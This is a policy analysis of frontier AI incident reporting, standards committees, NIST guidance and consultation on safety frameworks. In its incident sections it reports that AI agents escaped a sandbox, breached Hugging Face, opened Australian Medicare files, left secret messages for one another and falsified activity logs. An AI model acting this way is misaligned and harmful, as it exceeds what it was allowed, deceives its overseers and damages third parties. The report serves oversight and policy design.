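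These texts help show how serious the Forum's worry about accidental reporting is. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin as soon as a developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and those facts could come from a rival through the Forum. For now the danger is small, because an ordinary jailbreak or a failed test doesn't meet the definition of an incident. The danger would grow if legislators widened the definition. They could avoid the problem by stating in law that contributing to a sharing scheme is not in itself evidence of a violation. They should not exempt the underlying event from reporting, because companies could then avoid the reporting requirement by telling their competitors first.

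### What authorities do with the reports

California and New York both exempt developers' incident reports from their public-records laws. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

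Standard-setters will learn little from these summaries if few events qualify as incidents. Because there are only a few large developers, officials may also have to remove a lot of detail to keep a company anonymous. California can send full reports to the federal government, which could include NIST, and New York can send them to other government bodies, but neither state's law provides for sending them to a standards committee.

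Large developers must also give each state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An official could therefore learn about a worrying model before anything has gone wrong, but only if the developer has assessed the right risk. The summary also need not mention particular near misses.

California will find it harder than New York to correct a definition of "critical safety incident" that proves too narrow. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to several of the law's definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, but that definition isn't among them. New York's yearly report can include recommendations to change any part of the state's law.

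### Who was told about the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the attack itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to one of its own tests only days later. OpenAI then publicly acknowledged that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had been responsible. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

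The public first heard about the breach from its victim, Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, California's reporting law would probably not have revealed it. On 10 August a state official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The text of the law makes that decision less obvious than it sounds. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the rule on deception was likely to apply. That rule excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability, although KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs. It is debatable whether this amounts to deceiving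 OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but the state had given its answer before METR's findings appeared.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities but does not give the date, so it isn't clear whether the company met the Code's deadline. It also notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such an incident, nor do they require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

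In August OpenAI published its own report on the breach, explaining how its agents had reached the internet during an internal test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent report the same month that concentrated on what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Readers could trust these findings more because they came from outside OpenAI.

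But OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public learned a great deal about the agents from the two reports, but got no independent account of what OpenAI's managers knew before July and what they did about it.

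This is a serious gap for standard-setters. A committee writing rules on monitoring needs to know whether the warning in May was too weak to notice, or whether staff noticed it and carried on. A weak warning would call for better detection, while a decision to carry on would call for a rule on who has the authority to stop a test. California's attorney general has announced an investigation that may settle this, but members of Congress who demanded OpenAI's records had obtained little by September.

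### The Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

At least 72 days passed between the access and the notice, including at least 32 before OpenAI knew of the access. Only better monitoring, not a reporting deadline, could have shortened that first delay, because every deadline in the American laws and the EU Code starts when the developer discovers or suspects an incident.

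The second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The table shows when notice would have been due if each deadline had applied.

| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| California: 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

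Opening files without causing death or injury would not normally count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, and New York's law was not yet in force. If both states' deadlines had applied, notice on 10 September would have been at least a week late in New York, and on time in California only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. The EU's rules might have applied if the access was serious enough to count as a cybersecurity breach.

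Even if all three rules had applied, they would have required OpenAI to notify officials in Sacramento, New York and Brussels, but not to tell Australia. The Forum treats contacting the victim as part of incident response, which the company organises for itself. Yet the victim usually has the most urgent need to know, because it can check what the agent saw and warn the people affected. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to promptly tell any organisation whose systems their models have entered without permission.

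### Whether to make companies report near misses

The Forum would keep the sharing of near misses and minor anomalies voluntary. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, and that companies would interpret a vague one differently. GovAI instead recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those that happen during training, evaluation and internal use, and having independent investigators examine the serious ones.

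The argument for requiring developers to report incidents is that voluntary channels can keep failures from the public. According to GovAI, the public knows about the recent incidents only because of independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and AI firms that chose to disclose. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED points out that a developer's silence doesn't show that nothing has happened. The Forum's agreement can't reassure anyone about this because its contents are confidential. Members could share a lesson responsibly with each other without telling customers, and perhaps victims.

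The Forum is right that a duty to report every "concerning signal" would be unworkable. That objection is much less convincing against a duty to report every time a model gets into someone else's computer system, which is fairly easy to recognise and ought to be rare. Officials could easily have handled the three security incidents that Anthropic reported after reviewing its test runs.

The state laws keep incident reports confidential, so compulsory reporting would not inform the public unless legislators also decided what to publish. They could reasonably let a company report quickly and in confidence, then require a public account once it has fixed the weakness. GovAI also proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports, and having authorities check that developers make the fixes they promise. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long experience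 with encouraging candid reports and checking fixes.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

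The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of near misses to NASA because it has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

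People in aviation clearly trust the system, since they have sent it more than two million reports. Its effect on accidents is harder to measure. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but nobody can say how much of that came from reporting. The regulator credits new aircraft and regulations, along with a joint programme with the airlines that analysed accident and incident data.

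The lesson for AI is to send voluntary reports of near misses to a neutral body that protects the person reporting but publishes what it learns. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) recommended a de-identified channel of this kind for engineers and whistleblowers, together with a compulsory federal repository. Anonymity will be harder than in aviation because there are thousands of pilots but few frontier developers, and many readers could guess which company had 1,200 agents running in one test.

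Sharing a warning may not prevent an accident if the company that receives it doesn't act, as happened in the nuclear industry. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor urged his employer to send new instructions to other plants. The company still had not done so in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company, made much the same mistake after a similar valve failure, and part of the core melted.

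Within the year, the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports of events, sends the lessons to every plant and inspects how each plant is run. The typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened regulation in those years, so the improvement can't all be credited to the institute, but the figures at least measure events in the plants.

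The best-known failure also occurred at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, although the industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years. The regulator's review concluded that the regulator, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up adequately on experience elsewhere. An AI sharing scheme therefore needs someone to check that members have acted on warnings. The Forum already distributes warnings, but its published description of the agreement includes no such checks.

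### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

On 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach became public, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in incident-response standards and practices. The speakers included the heads of the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Incident Database, and a Hugging Face representative joined a panel on who is responsible when AI agents cause an incident.

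*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. The second covers cases where people misuse an AI system or it malfunctions, causing harm. NIST planned one workstream to update existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents to cover attacks on AI, and another to recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety.

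The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit neatly into either workstream because it was a malfunction for OpenAI, whose agents did something it had not authorised, and a cyberattack for Hugging Face, which stores other people's models. Each company would need guidance that takes the other into account, especially on how the victim can find out whose agent it is dealing with. GovAI calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer because of the same problem.

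NIST's working definition of misuse and malfunction also requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. Guidance for developers that covered only actual harm would apply when an agent damaged another company's systems, but not when it got in and left without doing damage.

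The definition could also affect how developers meet state reporting duties. California and New York can both allow a developer to meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal "guidance document" instead, if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If NIST's guidance came to include such requirements and a state adopted it, the developer would have to follow it or break state law. New York would still receive copies of the reports. NIST's two workstreams cover responding to incidents rather than reporting them, so neither state could use the results this way unless NIST added rules on what to report and when.

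## Turning company practice into a written standard

On 16 October 2026, five months after the May workshop, NIST published its first guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents with little human supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. They also define a near miss, which NIST's working definition in May had left out.

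An agency can work this quickly because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. A consensus standard usually takes years, and a developer that wants its knowledge included has to contribute at several stages.

### The route and how long it takes

A developer that has learned to test every model twice, with and without its safeguards, and thinks everyone should do the same can begin by publishing the method, alone or through an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists seven publications of this kind, from a 2023 paper on red-teaming to a 2025 report on risk thresholds. NIST may then put the idea into a guideline or an early draft and ask for comments. Eventually somebody proposes a project to a standards body, whose committee writes the text, votes on it and answers objections.

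| Stage | What a developer can contribute | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Methods, results and failed approaches | Months to years |
| NIST draft | Advice on scope, and templates it already uses | About 16 months from launch to the first full zero draft |
| Public comment | Evidence and replacement wording | Often six to nine weeks |
| New project | Support for, or objections to, the proposed scope | 30 days to respond to an American project notice |
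| Committee work | Staff who draft text and explain test results | One to three years |
| Ballot and public review | Votes and reasoned objections | One to three months a round |
| Publication | Early use, and reports of unclear clauses | Weeks |
| Revision | Incident data and evidence of what failed | A review every five years at ISO |

ANSI's weekly bulletin, *Standards Action* (2025), publishes notices of American standards projects. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The early stages matter most to a developer with unusual knowledge, because the project's scope determines which subjects the committee will discuss. By the time of the ballot, an objector can often get a clause corrected but will struggle to add a missing subject.

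NIST considers terminology, testing methods and security urgent and ready for standards. But it thinks testing datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard) need more scientific work first, and that interpretability (the study of why a model produces its outputs) needs much more. A developer with findings on interpretability would do better to publish research than to propose a standard.

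### NIST's zero drafts

NIST launched its zero drafts project in March 2025 because people wanted AI standards sooner and also wanted a wider range of people to help write them. These demands are hard to meet together, so NIST consults widely before a committee starts work, which lets the committee begin with a thorough text.

The agency offered four topics:

- documentation of AI models and datasets
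- testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST shortens to TEVV
- concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and the organisations involved
- technical ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks

After hearing from the public, NIST chose documentation and testing, and adjusted both to limit their overlap with existing projects. The testing draft, which was still an outline in late July 2026, will offer a general framework rather than focus on particular methods.

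The documentation draft is further along. NIST released a version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026 and opened it for comment until 16 September. Its templates list the fields that a developer should or could fill in when describing a model or dataset to the public. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the templates should make such documents easier to compare and help organisations that can't afford to design their own. NIST may still use late comments when it contributes to later standards work.

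Frontier developers already publish system cards, so they know which details outsiders ask for and which are dangerous to publish. A developer could propose that a standard template include a field for each test's time limit and token budget, which the reviewers of Anthropic's biological tests needed to compare the model with people. If the template used "could" rather than "should" for this field, many developers would probably leave it blank.

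Developers can comment by email, speak at listening sessions or work through NIST's consortium. The consortium has task groups on the testing draft and on documentation templates, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Emails to NIST become part of the public record, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May 2026 that NIST hadn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders could therefore read a developer's emailed comments on a draft but not learn what the developer's staff argued in a task group. NIST could fix this by publishing a summary of each group's advice alongside the draft.

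The next version of the documentation draft may be the last before NIST submits it to a standards body, which will probably change it further. Dunietz wrote in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides on the pilot, that NIST was excited to see whether the process could speed up and broaden standards work. That depends on how much time the committee saves, and no committee had received a zero draft when NIST released the July text.

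### A standard for frontier AI risk

INCITS, the American standards body with an AI committee, has a project much closer to the subject of safety frameworks. It is Project 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", where "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the work on 16 June and invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The standard is to cover the whole cycle of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including cyber and biological threats.

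INCITS has most likely approved the project to develop the framework, and not a finished text. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the draft agenda for a conference on 29 July, calls the framework "newly approved", but only six weeks earlier ANSI had been recruiting people to develop it. Neither the agenda nor the recruitment notice gives a date for a public draft or a ballot.

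The agenda explains that the framework draws on the risk-management processes that leading developers have published, so their safety frameworks are source material for the standard. A developer that publishes a vague framework therefore gives the committee little specific to work with.

The Frontier Model Forum has been prominent in the project from the start. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard in ANSI's announcement and moderated the conference session on it, with speakers from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum had already asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, though as an appendix to the testing draft rather than a full standard like the INCITS project. It also hoped NIST would submit the result to the international subcommittee, SC 42. The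 INCITS committee prepares the American position for SC 42, so its members could later propose the new standard's text there.

The committee's hardest problem is the lack of data. Engineers can count how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers in July discussed how capability thresholds and threat models could substitute for this data. Developers can help by explaining how they chose their thresholds and which warning signs turned out to be false alarms. If they share only their published frameworks, the committee will have the thresholds but not the evidence it needs to judge them.

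### What changed in the guidance on misuse

NIST AI 800-1 is a guideline on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. It shows how far comments can change a text when the agency has the final say. NIST released the first draft in July 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) requested four main changes:

- **Marginal risk:** state explicitly whether developers should measure the risk that a model adds to what other tools already provide.
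- **Expertise:** explain which outside experts developers should consult, such as virologists with laboratory experience.
- **Transparency:** warn that publishing too much about a test can help attackers or contaminate training data. A developer might publish some of the prompts and keep the rest hidden.
- **Models and systems:** distinguish a model from the product built on it, which usually has extra safeguards.

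NIST published a second draft in January 2025. In its announcement, the agency highlighted an explicit marginal-risk approach, new material on cyber, chemical and biological risks, and more guidance on open models and on other companies in the supply chain. The marginal-risk approach met the Forum's first request, but the Forum can't take all the credit. Dozens of others also commented, and NIST had already told developers in the first draft to compare a model with alternative resources. The Forum also pointed out in its letter that another Commerce Department agency had explicitly defined marginal risk in its report on open models. It would be much easier to see whose comments influenced the draft if NIST published a document listing each request with the agency's decision and reasons.

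The change on marginal risk deserves scrutiny because it can favour developers through the "risk creep" that the Forum itself has described. The Forum repeated the request in 2025 for the testing standard. A committee could accept the change and still prevent risk creep by fixing the baseline, as OpenAI did when it chose the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

### What a useful technical comment contains

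Responses to CAISI's request for information on securing AI agents show the range of what companies send. The deadline was 9 March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), writing for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarised more than 80 substantive filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

One of the most useful and narrowest points came from Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent. It recommended running agents in virtual machines rather than containers. Both isolate a program, but containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape. Because Cognition named a control and a weaker alternative and explained the difference, NIST's staff can test the claim without trusting the company.

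Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the definitions of an incident in federal information-security law and in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The October practices address these cases as control incidents. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, unlike a cybersecurity incident, where somebody attacks a system. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

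This is the closest match between developers' comments and a later government text, but other events also pushed NIST in that direction. More than 400 people joined the May workshop, and the Hugging Face breach became public in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a consortium task group on agents also gave feedback on the practices.

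Numbers help when they bear on a decision the drafters have to make. Several companies and the Frontier Model Forum wanted at least one safeguard that sits outside the model and enforces its rules the same way every time. Two policy organisations cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time, which is a strong reason not to rely on the model's own refusals. The Consumer Technology Association's estimate of $450–650 billion in annual revenue by 2030 doesn't help drafters decide what a safeguard should do.

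For example, suppose a draft requires developers to test a model once, before release. A developer comments that it retested its last eight models six months after release and found that better prompting had raised three of them above a warning level. It describes the settings it used, acknowledges that eight models is a small sample, and proposes wording requiring a retest every six months. This gives the drafters a specific clause to change, evidence of the problem, and a proposed fix to debate.

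The Forum's 2025 comment on the testing outline is well reasoned. It compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray program's inputs and outputs are narrow, so a committee can specify in advance what to test, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The comment's evidence is weaker, because it refers NIST to the Forum's technical reports and gives no test results. A drafter can learn from it which methods the members favour, but not how often those methods give misleading results.

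This may be partly because NIST publishes the comments it receives. A developer can avoid making sensitive results public by stating its conclusion in the comment and offering the results to CAISI under a testing agreement.

### What frameworks and standards can learn from each other

A committee that starts from developers' frameworks needs to know what those frameworks leave out. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. These are mainly ISO 31000, which covers risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. The comparison follows the stages used in the standards.

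| Stage | Common gap in the frameworks | Common gap in the standards | Recommendation for a new standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Little on resources for the people responsible | Little on incident reports or outside testing | Separate management from oversight, and define when to bring in outsiders |
| Criteria | Few reasons for the chosen thresholds | Assume a system with a known use | Justify thresholds and tie them to likelihood and severity |
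| Identification | A fixed list of risks | Techniques that few people have tried on frontier AI | Explain how the developer would find a new risk |
| Analysis | Heavy reliance on model evaluations | No early-warning tests that trigger deeper ones | Use several methods and explain how to combine them |
| Decision | Little on how results are weighed | Options described only in general terms | Set the options in advance, including stopping development |
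| Treatment | Safeguards listed without a plan for applying them | Few safeguards specific to AI | Justify the safeguards and assess the remaining risk |

The most important gap is probably in the criteria. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, and it's unclear whether the same label means the same level of danger in different fields.

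Suppose a "High" biological risk meant a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a "High" cyber risk meant a 1-in-100 chance each year of an attack that kills 100. The expected deaths would be ten a year from biological attacks and one a year from cyber attacks. A developer that required equally strong safeguards for both would be accepting ten times as much expected harm from biological attacks, perhaps without realising it.

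Ziosi and colleagues want developers to make these comparisons possible, but they can't supply the missing data. If a committee demands exact probabilities, developers may invent them. The committee could reasonably ask for ranges and the assumptions behind them, and require developers to revise the ranges when new evidence arrives.

Differences in vocabulary are a smaller problem, but they can also cause misunderstandings. Developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, while ISO uses "risk evaluation" to mean the later step of comparing the results with the organisation's criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Two committee members could agree that "evaluation is complete" when one means that the tests have finished and the other means that someone has accepted the risk.

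The comparison is limited because Ziosi and colleagues relied on documents, and they acknowledge that developers may do internally some of what their frameworks omit. They also didn't measure whether companies that follow ISO 31000 have fewer accidents. The recommendations are best used as a list of questions that the INCITS draft should address.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

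California's Senate Bill 53 can give an INCITS standard legal force without making it compulsory. The law requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate standards and industry-consensus best practices, but a developer could say that it uses very little of a given standard. If its framework says that it follows the standard, however, the state can fine it for failing to do so.

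Audit laws can have a similar effect, because auditors need criteria to audit against. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the city wrote rules that specify what auditors must calculate. If a legislature required audits of frontier developers without such rules, auditors would probably use the closest published standard. The companies in the September 2026 White House accord already face this problem, because their deadline for hiring auditors comes before the deadline for minimum standards, and probably before INCITS has a finished text.

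Courts, buyers and insurers can also push companies to follow a standard. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's agent-security guidance to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence lawsuits and to enter federal purchasing rules and insurance terms. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, makes a similar prediction about another non-binding NIST document. These are forecasts, but a 1995 federal law already directs agencies to use consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own.

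A company that follows a standard can still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug companies didn't supply radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A weak AI standard might therefore give developers less legal protection than they hope.

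The European route is more formal. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act only until a harmonised standard is available, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. Following the Code doesn't create that presumption. A developer that follows neither has to show compliance by other means.

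So far CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the Code will probably remain the main European route for frontier developers for some time. Developers also have a reason to contribute to ISO/IEC work, because European committees can adopt international standards, though they would have to add any AI Act requirements the international text lacks.

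### Whether developers will write rules that suit themselves

The people who know most about frontier AI risk work for companies that would have to pay for stricter rules. Company employees also dominate the standards committees. According to INCITS's *AI* page, the four officers of its AI committee work for CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. Of the 42 entries in a 2024 participant list on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page, five are federal agencies, two are universities and most of the rest are companies. One exception is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

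That list doesn't show that frontier developers were in control. Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft were on it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta weren't. Most of the companies were potential customers, suppliers or consultants. A hospital group like Kaiser Permanente has good reason to want safe models. But these companies may know too little about dangerous capabilities to challenge a developer's account of them.

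The situation in Europe is similar. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI worked for companies or consultancies. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code of Practice, but the Commission also invited model providers to separate workshops with the independent experts who chaired the drafting. The companies that would have to follow the Code thus had closer access to its drafters than most other participants.

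We can't infer from the companies' access how much they changed the text. Meta disliked enough of the published Code to refuse to sign it, and xAI objected to enough that it signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the companies clearly didn't get everything they wanted. They may still have weakened particular clauses, and finding out would require comparing successive drafts with the companies' requests.

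Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture the rules for agent security, because the filings came from model developers, identity services, cloud providers and many others with competing interests. They worry more that NIST will make one company's design the default and everyone else will have to build around it. ACT, a trade group for app makers, warned that guidance written with giant companies in mind could shut out small developers.

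Their reassurance applies less well to catastrophic risk. Dozens of companies sell security tools for agents, but only a handful have tested an unreleased frontier model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. If those few agree that a cheap test is good enough, competitors may lack the evidence to contradict them.

In the United States, ANSI's rules provide some protection by calling for a balance of interests. On safety standards, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the votes. Committees must also consider objections and allow appeals. How well the balance rules work depends on how a committee defines its groups, since a developer, its cloud provider and its consultant could each count as a separate interest. Outsiders also need money and staff time to attend, so a formal right to join isn't enough for a small charity.

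The greater danger may be that developers agree in good faith on a low standard. Most safety frameworks fall well short of the best provisions that developers have already published, so a committee that wrote down what most companies do would produce a weak standard. It could instead start from the strongest published version of each provision and require anyone who wants a weaker one to explain why. Governments or foundations could also pay independent testers to attend, and CAISI could tell the committee when a proposed test had failed to detect a danger in CAISI's own work.

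### Whether standards can keep up

NIST describes AI standards as "trailing the technology". ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017, but its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared only in December 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards supporting the AI Act. In a July 2026 timeline in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives*, Schlenoff (2026) dated the arrival of AI agents to 2024–25 and noted that no consensus standards for them yet existed. Once a standard is published, ISO reviews it only every five years, and developers will have replaced their models many times by then.

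Some of the delay in setting international standards helps them gain acceptance. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a small group of like-minded countries high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. SC 42, which includes countries such as Brazil, Egypt and India, is a more inclusive alternative. Other countries may not adopt a standard that a few rich countries wrote quickly, even if it is technically excellent.

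Committees can also write rules that are slow to become outdated, such as requirements to explain thresholds and retest after major changes. NIST took a flexible approach in its draft guideline NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. It accepted comments on the draft until 6 October (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). The drawback is that two developers could follow the same method and still produce results that can't be compared.

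A sensible division would put lasting duties in the consensus standard and current tests in a guideline that NIST can revise quickly. For example, the standard could require developers to test for biological risk with and without safeguards, and the guideline could describe the best available tests. Developers would send new evidence to NIST without waiting for the committee's next review.

If a standard with legal force required developers to follow the recommendations in NIST's latest guideline, NIST could change their obligations without a committee vote or a new law. The committee could prevent this by citing a dated edition of the guideline and holding a short ballot whenever NIST issued a new one. That would take a few months each time, much less than rewriting the whole standard.

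## Running a public comment process on a developer's safety framework

A developer can rewrite its safety framework without asking anyone outside the company, whereas an American standards committee has to put its draft out for public review before adopting it. Outsiders have good reason to want a say before a framework is final, because committees now use these frameworks as source material and California can fine a large developer for violating its own. A developer could give them a say without much money or staff time through public comment, an open invitation to send written views on a draft.

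### What the guidance asks for

Several outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework cover feedback. Under Govern 5.1, an organisation has policies for collecting, considering, prioritising and using feedback on a system's possible effects on individuals and society from people outside the team that built or deployed it. Under Govern 5.2, the team regularly works "adjudicated" feedback into the system's design, which means that somebody has to rule on the feedback first. Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and the organisation should use these reports when it evaluates the system. NIST also wants organisations to have staff for regular engagement (Map 5.2) and a way to capture users' input after deployment (Manage 4.1).

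A developer can meet most of these provisions without hearing from the public. "Outside the team" could mean another department. The provisions also mainly concern a particular system and its effects, whereas a safety framework is a policy covering many systems, including some that don't exist yet.

ISO 31000 describes a broader consultation step and advises organisations to seek feedback from appropriate people inside and outside them at every stage of managing a risk. This is partly to ensure that different views are considered when an organisation sets its risk criteria, which for a frontier developer include its capability thresholds. But the organisation decides who is appropriate, and the standard doesn't advise it to publish a draft or respond to comments.

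### What developers do now

Developers mostly rely on expert consultation, in which they choose whom to ask. These experts can see confidential results and examine them closely. In an open comment process, anyone can write in, including critics the developer would not have invited, but they can comment only on what the developer publishes.

Anthropic collects feedback on its Risk Reports from its staff and usually from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise". It must get a full outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. It asks the reviewers to publish their findings within 30 days. Its policy lists these findings under "Public comments", although Anthropic selects the reviewers.

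Outsiders have a smaller role when Anthropic changes the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but the process doesn't include a comment stage.

Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It explained its reasons in a post that day (Anthropic, 2026). The change partly concerned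 how much risk a company may impose on everyone else when its rivals are careless, which isn't only a technical question.

Anthropic revised two passages in version 3.0 after readers, by its account, pointed out that they were unclear. One described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it was referring to the rate of improvement in capabilities. It also stated more clearly that it could pause development even when its policy didn't require it to. The new text took effect on 2 April, after the ambiguous version had been in force for 37 days. If Anthropic had taken comments on a draft for a month, it might have fixed both problems before version 3.0 took effect.

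OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's risk assessments draw, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies. It doesn't list the general public. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot is a deep form of expert review, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication, but members of the public can't take part by writing in.

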